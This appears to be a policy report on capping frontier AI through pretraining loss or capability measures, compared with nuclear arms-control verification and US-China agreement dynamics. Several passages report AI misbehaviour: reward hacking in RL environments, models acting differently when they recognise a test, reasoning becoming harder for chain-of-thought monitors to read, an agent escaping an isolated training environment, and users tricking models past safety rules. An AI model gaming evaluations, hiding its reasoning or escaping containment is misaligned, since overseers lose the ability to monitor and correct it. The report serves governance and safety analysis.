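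Part of the gap comes from how each company divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose a model's total loss over a passage of 5,000 characters is 900. If the developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If another developer splits it into 1,250 tokens with the same total loss, the loss per token is 0.72. The loss per character is 0.18 in both cases.

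OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was not hard and that they had not made a specific proposal. They were right about adjusting for tokens, but differences in text are harder to correct for, because some text is easier to predict. The American government had a similar problem when it applied constants from Nevada to explosions in Kazakhstan, where the rock was different.

Explosions of known yield eventually helped to settle that argument, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could do the same here. An outside evaluator could run the same ten open models on each company's private text and work out how the two scales correspond. The evaluator would have to keep the text secret, because a developer who knew it could train a model to predict it badly. Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange all this before any limit took effect, whereas the American and Soviet governments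 exchanged their calibration data fourteen years after signing their treaty.

### Improvement after pretraining

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and better calibration would not answer it. He used OpenAI's own models as examples. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

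| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability, largely because of large-scale reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

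The relationship between the two measures also changes over time. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later training and the move to reasoning models. METR found that during 2026 OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before, but the capability index did not speed up as much.

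Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. He compared open-weight reasoning models of equal perplexity from different dates. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a two-year freeze on loss would still allow about a year's worth of ordinary progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap made companies put all their effort into the methods it didn't restrict, in which case progress could be faster than he estimates.

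Reinforcement learning would therefore be a substitute for lower pretraining loss, much as missile accuracy was a substitute for higher yield under the 150-kiloton limit. Yield directly made a warhead more destructive, whereas pretraining loss only helps predict what a finished model can do. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models, an objection that Anthropic raised and Lorica (2026) repeats in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The companies would then have those methods ready when the limit lifted.

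Pachocki had already partly conceded the point by asking for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's examples are strong evidence against capping loss alone, but loss might still be useful as one of several measures.

### Making a model look worse

Loss would also be easy to game, because a developer under a cap would want it to be high. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which lowers the loss. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a developer could change this schedule, train the model on an additional objective, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Even a developer that didn't intend to cheat could choose whichever of several reasonable methods gave the highest loss.

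OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss only 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so inflating its measured loss by 4% would make it look no stronger than the older model.

Kaplan thinks a capability index would be harder to game than a measure of loss, because customers pay for models that perform well, not for low loss. To get a poor score on the index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could catch the lie more easily. This argument is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own research, since no customer sees them. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it, which would undermine scores taken after reinforcement learning.

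Davidmanheim opposes relying on pretraining measures alone, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. He accepts that a developer could easily sabotage a model's score on a particular set of text. Muffling a nuclear explosion to distort measurements of it was much harder.

### Whether the cap would make models less safe

If a cap stopped companies from improving pretraining, they could build smaller, cheaper base models and apply much more reinforcement learning (RL) to them. They might also move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where the cap would not count it. Kaplan argues that the resulting models could be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring in one environment is flawed, intensive training can teach the model to exploit the flaw and to chase high scores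 in general.

His evidence includes four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. Anthropic used automated audits to score each model for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better.

| Model, from weakest base model to strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. The comparison does not directly test his prediction, because Anthropic did not give a weak base model enough extra reinforcement learning to match a strong one.

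OpenAI has a different worry about strong pretraining, which is that it could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Its researchers found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors less to read. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan accepts these findings and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier Claude models could. But he argues that the models used as monitors will also improve, and thinks it is riskier to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped.

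Both companies have an interest in which measure a cap uses. OpenAI's version would restrict pretraining, where Anthropic's latest unreleased model had just made a large gain. A limit on the capability of finished models would also affect Anthropic, whose November model scored 186.3 on its own index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Neither company has shown how strictly its preferred measure would limit its rival.

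### Anthropic's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add later measurements. Developers would track a general capability score after reinforcement learning, test whether a model can evade its monitors, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measurement is the most closely related to the concern about recursive self-improvement, but it is also the hardest to define because a company's research can speed up for several reasons at once.

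A developer can measure a model's loss before reinforcement learning starts, but it cannot know whether the finished model's score will exceed a capability cap until training ends. An AI agreement would therefore need a rule, like the 1974 treaty's "whoops" clause, for models that turn out stronger than expected. The rule would have to cover whether the developer could keep such a model.

The capability index also needs calibration, because Anthropic compared Claude models in their best internal configuration with OpenAI's models in their public configuration. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 176.4 may therefore be lower than it would be in OpenAI's best internal configuration.

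Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has instead proposed restricting how new models are used. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait a set number of days before letting it work on AI research, while evaluators tested it. In late November he also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Constantin reports that OpenAI had suspended work on its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of an isolated training environment. Both companies acted alone, so their actions did not test whether rivals would observe a common limit.

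### Who would check

Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies and test models that the public cannot use, which are the most likely to speed up AI research. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting such evaluators and giving them access similar to employees'.

An evaluator with this kind of access could check a loss score directly by running the base model on an agreed text, which is simpler than deciding whether an experiment counts as forbidden research. But no shared limit exists yet for evaluators to enforce. Redactions like those in METR's October study of Anthropic could also prevent one company from seeing the evidence that the other had complied.

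Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, AI companies agreed to establish standards and best practices to make their systems safer. Altman, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, believes that discussing perplexity could further those goals. An agreement to set standards, however, does not itself cap what a model can do.

American companies could not make Chinese developers follow a limit, so a cap would eventually need support from both governments. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, talked about joint guardrails on AI in November 2026. As of early December, neither governments nor companies have agreed on any limit on measured AI capability.

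## Whether forbidden AI research could be observed

An agreement restricting AI research, or capping what it produced, would be worth little if outsiders could not notice violations. The weapons agreements differed widely in what outsiders could see.

| Agreement | What it forbade | What outsiders could observe | Who watched | Substitute route left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150-kiloton limit, 1974 | Larger underground nuclear tests | Seismic waves | Each side's distant seismometers | Smaller tests, more accurate missiles |
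| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Seismic waves, radioactive gas | An international network and national intelligence | Simulation, subcritical experiments, fusion lasers |
| SALT II, 1979 | Flight tests of more than one new type of ICBM | Launches and telemetry | Radar and radio receivers | Better guidance for existing types |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Developing or testing mobile and space-based defences | Field tests | Satellites and radar | Laboratory research, tests of separate parts |
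| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing biological weapons | Almost nothing distinctive | National intelligence, with no inspectors | Defensive research on the same organisms |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Testing centrifuges beyond a permitted list | Machines and rotors in declared buildings | IAEA inspectors | Design on computers, slow work on listed models |

The limits held best where improving a weapon required a physical event that was hard to mistake for anything else. The Soviet Union probably kept to the 150-kiloton limit, and no country that signed the comprehensive ban has openly set off a nuclear explosion since signing. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, there was no such event to watch for, and the Soviet Union violated the treaty on a huge scale for nearly two decades. In Iran, where there was also no visible event, inspectors counted machines indoors instead,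 until Iran cut off their data.

Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and visibility did not always prevent violations. American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar early, but the Soviet Union took six years to agree to dismantle it. Even so, a government that expects to be caught has a reason not to cheat, and its rival has less reason to cheat first.

### Looking for a test explosion in AI research

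Training a full frontier model is the last step in AI research and the only one that always takes thousands of chips. It is the closest equivalent in AI research to a test explosion. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

The resemblance is limited because outsiders can see mainly the building. A seismometer detects the forbidden explosion itself, but a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether it is training a model, serving customers or analysing intelligence. Inspectors could measure how much power the chips draw, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such measurements would probably not identify the work reliably if a government was trying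 to disguise it. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites that need not be conspicuous.

The finished model might also reveal a secret project. If a company's new model is much more capable than its training compute and known methods can explain, someone has probably found a better method. Scher lists tests for such unexplained gains among the ways to check compliance with a research ban. These tests would work somewhat like detecting the radioactive gas that confirms a nuclear test, but people running a secret project would not submit their model for testing. Researchers also cannot yet predict well how capable a model should be, so a surprising score would justify little more than an investigation.

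If large training runs are the main visible event, forbidden research can be observed only to the extent that it depends on them. A team that can invent a better training method on a few chips need not do anything conspicuous until it uses the method.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. These innovations went into two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or into the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the chips. He then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various compute caps.

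About half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied could have been developed under a cap of 8 H100 GPUs. A cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have allowed about half. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The next table gives five of his examples. The last column shows how long the same number of operations would take on 16 H100s at full speed, though real experiments might take twice as long.

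| Innovation | Purpose | Total operations | Chips used, in H100-equivalents | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | The basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 42 minutes |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Runs a central step of the transformer faster | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 | 11 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | Balance a model's size against its training data | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown | 77 days |
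| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10²³ | Unknown | 281 days |
| ZeRO, 2019 | Divides the training of a large model among many chips | Negligible | 51 | Needs more chips |

The MIRI draft would leave groups of chips unmonitored up to a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Barnett's list gives the hardware used for 23 of the 36 innovations. Fifteen of those stayed within the limit, and two of the other eight exceeded it by less than 3%. All eight are techniques for training large models across many chips or within limited memory, which a small secret team would hardly need.

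The draft's limits on training would not have caught much more. In 24 of the 36 cases, all the experiments together used less than 10²² FLOP, the size at which a single run would need approval. No case reached 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the draft prohibits a run.

These numbers probably make research look somewhat easier to hide than it is. Ten of the 13 innovations with no hardware figure took more than 10²² FLOP, so the sample with known hardware overrepresents small experiments. The original papers also leave out most failed attempts. Experiments have also been growing, with total operations rising about 2.5-fold a year and hardware about 2.1-fold. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10²² FLOP. If the trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would use around 1,000 H100s, and a cap might then slow research.

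Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models. His figures show what researchers used, which may be well above what they needed.

Barnett works at MIRI, and his result supports MIRI's argument that a cap on compute must come with a ban on research. The same result also implies that the ban would be harder to enforce. Scher considers groups of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

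Small violations would matter more under a limit on AI research than under the nuclear test ban. A nuclear test with a yield of a few kilograms of TNT would escape notice, though a designer would learn little from it. But the experiments behind the transformer, probably the most important AI invention of the past decade, would take less than an hour on a group of chips that nobody would be monitoring.

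### Whether new methods must be proved at scale

A method that works in a small experiment may be useless in a large model, and researchers often find out only by trying it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the most valuable methods depend on scale. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and found that together they made training less than ten times more efficient.

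They then trained models of several sizes to see whether any of the savings grew. The transformer's did. Compared with the older design it replaced, called an LSTM, it needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, they put the saving at 352-fold. Better balancing of model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6:

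352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On this account, a secret team with a few chips gains much less from a good method than a large company would, and may not recognise the method's value. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would hinder the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. Scher agrees that anyone testing such ideas properly would need more chips and would be easier to detect.

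The history of the transformer weakens this reply. Its inventors needed less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100, and its advantage was already clear at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues themselves detected its growing advantage with models of at most 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), tiny by current standards. A secret team could likewise train a series of small models and extrapolate from the results.

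The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation and is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. The study also covers nothing after 2023, so it misses the recent gains from reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers were building ever larger models, which may be why researchers found methods that favour large models. If an agreement stopped the growth in model size, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

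A secret team could therefore probably find promising methods without being noticed, but it could not be sure they worked without a large run, just as warhead designers cannot be sure of a new design without a test. A ban on large runs would prevent the team from confirming its methods, and inspectors would have some chance of detecting a violation. A government could still collect untested methods to use once it abandoned the agreement.

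### When the researchers are software

Automated AI research might let a secret project do more with the same chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as compute. If it is above 1, enough automated researchers could make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. If it is below 1, progress would eventually stall however many researchers there were. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024.

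The estimate was 2.58 when all research compute was counted alike, but about zero under the assumption that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. An estimate of zero means that extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. The data cannot show which assumption is right, because they include only 27 observations and rely on some rough guesses about how the companies divided their compute.

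Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives reasons to expect compute to be a weaker bottleneck. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips could support also fell over the previous decade, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. A more recent survey, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), still calls the evidence on compute mixed.

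This dispute is mostly about companies with very large data centres. In a hidden group of 16 chips, the AI systems doing the research would take up chips that their own experiments needed. Such a group can still support a real project. The draft agreement also limits an unmonitored group to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, and a model with 600 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would use less than half of that. Anthropic's agents used $18,000 of compute for their project on supervising stronger models, less than 4% of the price of 16 H100s in 2025. Epoch AI gave each model in its October 2026 test 3,000 hours of chip time, which 16 chips could provide in about eight days. Neither model invented a useful method, so at present a small hidden group of chips would allow many attempts, with uncertain results.

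Automation would also remove the best source of information on secret programmes, which is the people who work in them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector. At present, a secret AI project needs both chips and rare experts, who might talk to a foreign government, leave a trail of job changes and flights, or suddenly stop publishing. Scher points out that once models can do the research, a project needs only the chips. People would still have to buy and maintain them, but a technician who maintains servers may not know what the models on them are doing.

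The project would also need a copy of a capable model. Governments could try to control the leading models as they control enriched uranium, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Scher doubts that companies' security could stop a determined state from stealing a model.

Research would also not stand out from other work on the chips. A manager of automated researchers would send a model text and receive text back, just as a company's customers do. Scher and Thiergart describe one way to separate this kind of use from training. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The outside link would be fast enough for text but too slow for the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. This could help stop a large training run spread across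 several groups, but it would not distinguish a model debugging a shop's website from one designing a new training method, because both produce text.

### What inspectors could learn from machine researchers

Inspectors would have to read what those two models wrote to tell them apart. They could do so because an AI agent's instructions, code and experimental results all pass through computers that can store them, and another AI system can search the records for forbidden work. A human scientist can work out a forbidden idea without leaving any record and deny it in an interview. Companies already scan for prohibited uses of their models, such as cyberattacks. Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list, and that monitoring software this closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

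Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, to check that the chips did what their owner reported. Scher and Thiergart suggest this, and they also suggest training models to refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought such training would probably be feasible for the models of that time after a few years of research. No government could expect the same refusal from its scientists, but the owner of a model could retrain a copy to drop it, and the method might fail on much more capable models.

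The records would have gaps. A user could disguise a forbidden experiment as permitted work, much as people now trick models into ignoring their safety rules. Models are also becoming able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so the stored text may leave out the step that mattered. And keeping the records would be much easier for a company than proving to foreign inspectors that they were complete.

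Complete records would create a different problem by exposing everything else the laboratory was doing. Daley warns that even summaries could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how quickly a country could assemble its chips for an emergency. A rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI. He expects a vicious circle in which each side, fearing such analysis, hands over less, and the resulting uncertainty leads the other to demand more. Early in 1963, Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a total test ban and Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two governments settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

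All these records would come from chips that inspectors already knew about. Automation would therefore make declared laboratories easier to monitor and secret ones harder to find, so the first inventory of chips would matter a great deal. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to locate and register every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues expect that if countries simply volunteered this information, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

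## Speed, private ownership and civilian use

Inspectors could find every violation and still be too late. The weapons agreements usually allowed more time to respond than an AI agreement would. American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have been used, and the Iran deal was designed so that Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. A finished AI model can be used immediately. Daley points out that if inspectors detect a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they can report the violation but the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

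### How a pause loses time

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the model, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their best AI but continue safety research. Gan asks how much time each would have to respond if the other secretly advanced, and whether enough monitoring to deter such an advance would be worth its cost.

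The follower does its own research and also picks up methods from the leader, a process Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating starts from the same capability but does its own research twice as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6, or to 5.7 months if it waits two years, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

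Gan then scores each outcome for a country.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries comply | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If a country discovers cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are racing again. A cheater who faces a probability p of discovery can therefore expect a score of

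1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

The expected score for cheating falls to 2.5, the same as for complying, when p, the chance of being caught, is about 32%. Monitoring at that level removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

If inspectors expose a cheater on average m times a month, their chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). When w is shorter, m must be higher for that chance to reach 32%, and inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27 × m. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from complying and racing.

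| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Score for complying, after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The countries break even when the catch-up time is 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

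An agreement could last longer if it also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, with inspectors verifying this. Gan estimates that matched research would cut the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. That makes complying slightly more valuable and extends cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. By then so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a cheater could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out an agreement from the first day.

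### What the dates depend on

In Gan's model, the catch-up time must fall whatever the scores are, as long as compute keeps growing and the follower can do some research of its own. An agreement that also froze both countries' compute would stop this decline.

The dates are much less reliable. Gan calls the scores illustrative. They are calculated from the values placed on survival and control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. Changing other inputs can also change the dates considerably.

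| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research | Never |

The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it for military advantage. In the main example, even if a follower overtakes the paused leader, the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. If only that result mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

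Gan's main example also uses milder risks than the scenario behind the model, in which a race at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so at first its threat to restart would deter nobody. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous and the threat more believable. In that scenario, cooperation is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

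The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose estimates Gan uses, has proposed a five-year American-Chinese pause. On Gan's main assumptions, such a pause would need either much cheaper monitoring or a limit on the growth of compute, as well as a deadline for detecting cheating that tightened over time. A one-year deadline would be adequate on the first day. But if the follower began cheating a year into the pause and inspectors took ten months to notice, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

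### Research that belongs to companies

Governments ran or paid for most of the weapons programmes, so they could stop the work by withholding money. Congress enforced the ABM Treaty's limit on tests in space that way. It cannot stop frontier AI development by the same means, because investors and customers pay for it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who paid for that growth would lose money if a treaty stopped the company from building better models.

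Companies also fear falling behind one another. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. A private agreement among the companies might break American competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. A government limit could avoid both problems by binding every company in the country.

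Private ownership makes limits easier to enforce in some ways. A company has to obey its own country's laws, whereas no court can force a great power to keep a treaty. Employees of American companies can also speak out more safely than Soviet weapons scientists could. These advantages would be smaller if a government secretly wanted the research to continue and protected the company doing it.

### What inspection gives away

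Company secrets would make inspection harder to accept. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. A state needs enough access to know that its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in an arms race or a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access lets the inspecting side confirm compliance without exposing too much of the other side.

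How much an inspector has to see depends on the technology. Daley describes how Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. Satellites can count silos from outside, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

Daley places AI data centres between those cases because they are easy to recognise but may mix civilian and military work. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how the chips are connected, how heavily they are used and what the training job contains. Inspectors could also learn from the answers which sites support national security work and how a company organises its most valuable process.

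Software that detects a hidden training run from power and network records can also combine those records with satellite images, hiring and publications to estimate when a company will finish its next model. Daley concludes that better monitoring can leave less room for an agreement, because the inspected country will hand over less information.

He proposes that monitoring equipment report whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and that the inspected country be able to check what information has left its buildings. He calls this requirement filterability. For example, a chip might certify that a training run stayed below the limit without revealing the method used. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

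Joint testing could help. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter testing cycles.

Gan's monitoring cost covers the resources spent on inspection but leaves out the value of exposed secrets. In the main example, if including those secrets raised each country's monitoring cost by more than about three-quarters, neither would have reason to sign, even at the start.

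### Whether a narrow band of research can be forbidden

Most of the weapons limits placed little burden on civilians. Few businesses needed nuclear explosions, and governments eventually gave up plans to use them to dig canals. The Iran deal could restrict enrichment with little effect on nuclear power because most power stations use uranium enriched far below the level needed for a bomb. AI research has no comparable gap between civilian and dangerous work.

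Scher and colleagues still think a government could ban a limited range of research while exempting applications such as medical diagnosis. They accept that humanity could probably survive some of AI's other dangers, so they concentrate on systems that could permanently take power from people. A program that only reads X-rays is not a step towards such a system, so a regulator could reasonably exempt it.

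This view has some historical support. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that European powers restricted poison gas, submarines and other industrial weapons between 1868 and 1936 without trying to stop advances in chemistry or engines. They also think a weapon may be easier to ban before armed forces depend on it. They write about military uses of AI, where they expect narrow, clear prohibitions to work better than a general ban.

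Narrow rules have also failed. Before the First World War, states had banned only poison gas released by projectiles, so Germany's use of chlorine from canisters at Ypres was technically legal. In war, states have generally obeyed complete bans better than rules with exceptions. Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. They compare AI to electricity, and a ban on all AI to a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. A ban on better general-purpose models would be narrower than a ban on all AI, but it would still cover something that companies and governments value highly.

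A ban could exempt many specialised medical systems, because a model can get better at designing drugs without getting better at programming. But exempting programming models would also permit much of the progress towards automated AI research. Customers want models that can plan, write and test long programs, and a model that does this well can also do much of the work in AI research.

Even with the medical exemption, people would lose some treatments or get them later, because doctors and biologists use general-purpose models too. Whether the ban is worthwhile despite this depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the ban would reduce that risk.

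### Why the state that is behind resists a freeze

A rule that treats two countries equally can still preserve one country's lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. If both countries stopped AI research, China would remain behind. The United States made the Soviet Union a similar offer in 1970, when it proposed a ban on testing multiple warheads, which it had already tested.

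Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century have made officials wary of deals that might lock China into second place. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who see both American calls to slow down AI and American refusals to do so as ways to contain China. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, so it is better evidence of an official line than of private opinion.

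The two countries may also disagree about whether trust has to come before rules and inspections. According to an essay published by China-US Focus, Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust, whereas Chinese diplomats more commonly expect trust before cooperation. If so, an American offer that began with inspections would require China to cooperate before it trusted the United States.

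The leading country has its own reason to refuse. Daley notes that if a large lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the leader would gain nothing from monitoring that warned its rival. In Gan's model, if the leader could expect 60% of the control after a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would stop being worthwhile after 2.9 months instead of 18.9.

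*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), written with Simon Goldstein, accepts that China will refuse to be permanently second. It argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop that threat in exchange for an agreement in which both countries slow down. The threat is meant to make refusal less attractive, since a country that expects to catch up by racing has little reason to stop. Eighteen months earlier, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) had suggested a friendlier solution, in which both governments would support the same laboratory.

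Export controls on chips are the obvious way to slow China's AI development, but China can retaliate. The United States has steadily tightened its controls since October 2022, and *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) notes that China responded by restricting exports of critical minerals. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Lawfare.

China may also need American chips less than the threat assumes. According to Fudan University, President Trump said in May 2026 that China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own". American policy is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but calls a middle path more likely. Salib's plan would work only if China believed that the United States would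 tighten the controls if talks failed and relax them if talks succeeded.

Relaxing chip controls would also make an agreement harder to keep. China would gain compute, which would leave the United States less time to respond to a secret advance. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

The United States could offer other benefits. Scher and Thiergart imagine that China threatens war over American companies' lead, and that the resulting agreement mostly restricts those companies. In return for accepting its weaker position, China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Sharing the gains would be safer, because Chinese researchers could learn from the models.

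The United States could also slow its own companies before reaching a deal. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this would slow China too, because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. In Gan's model, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. This is consistent with that argument but isn't independent support for it, because the figure is derived from the AI Futures Project's own estimates.

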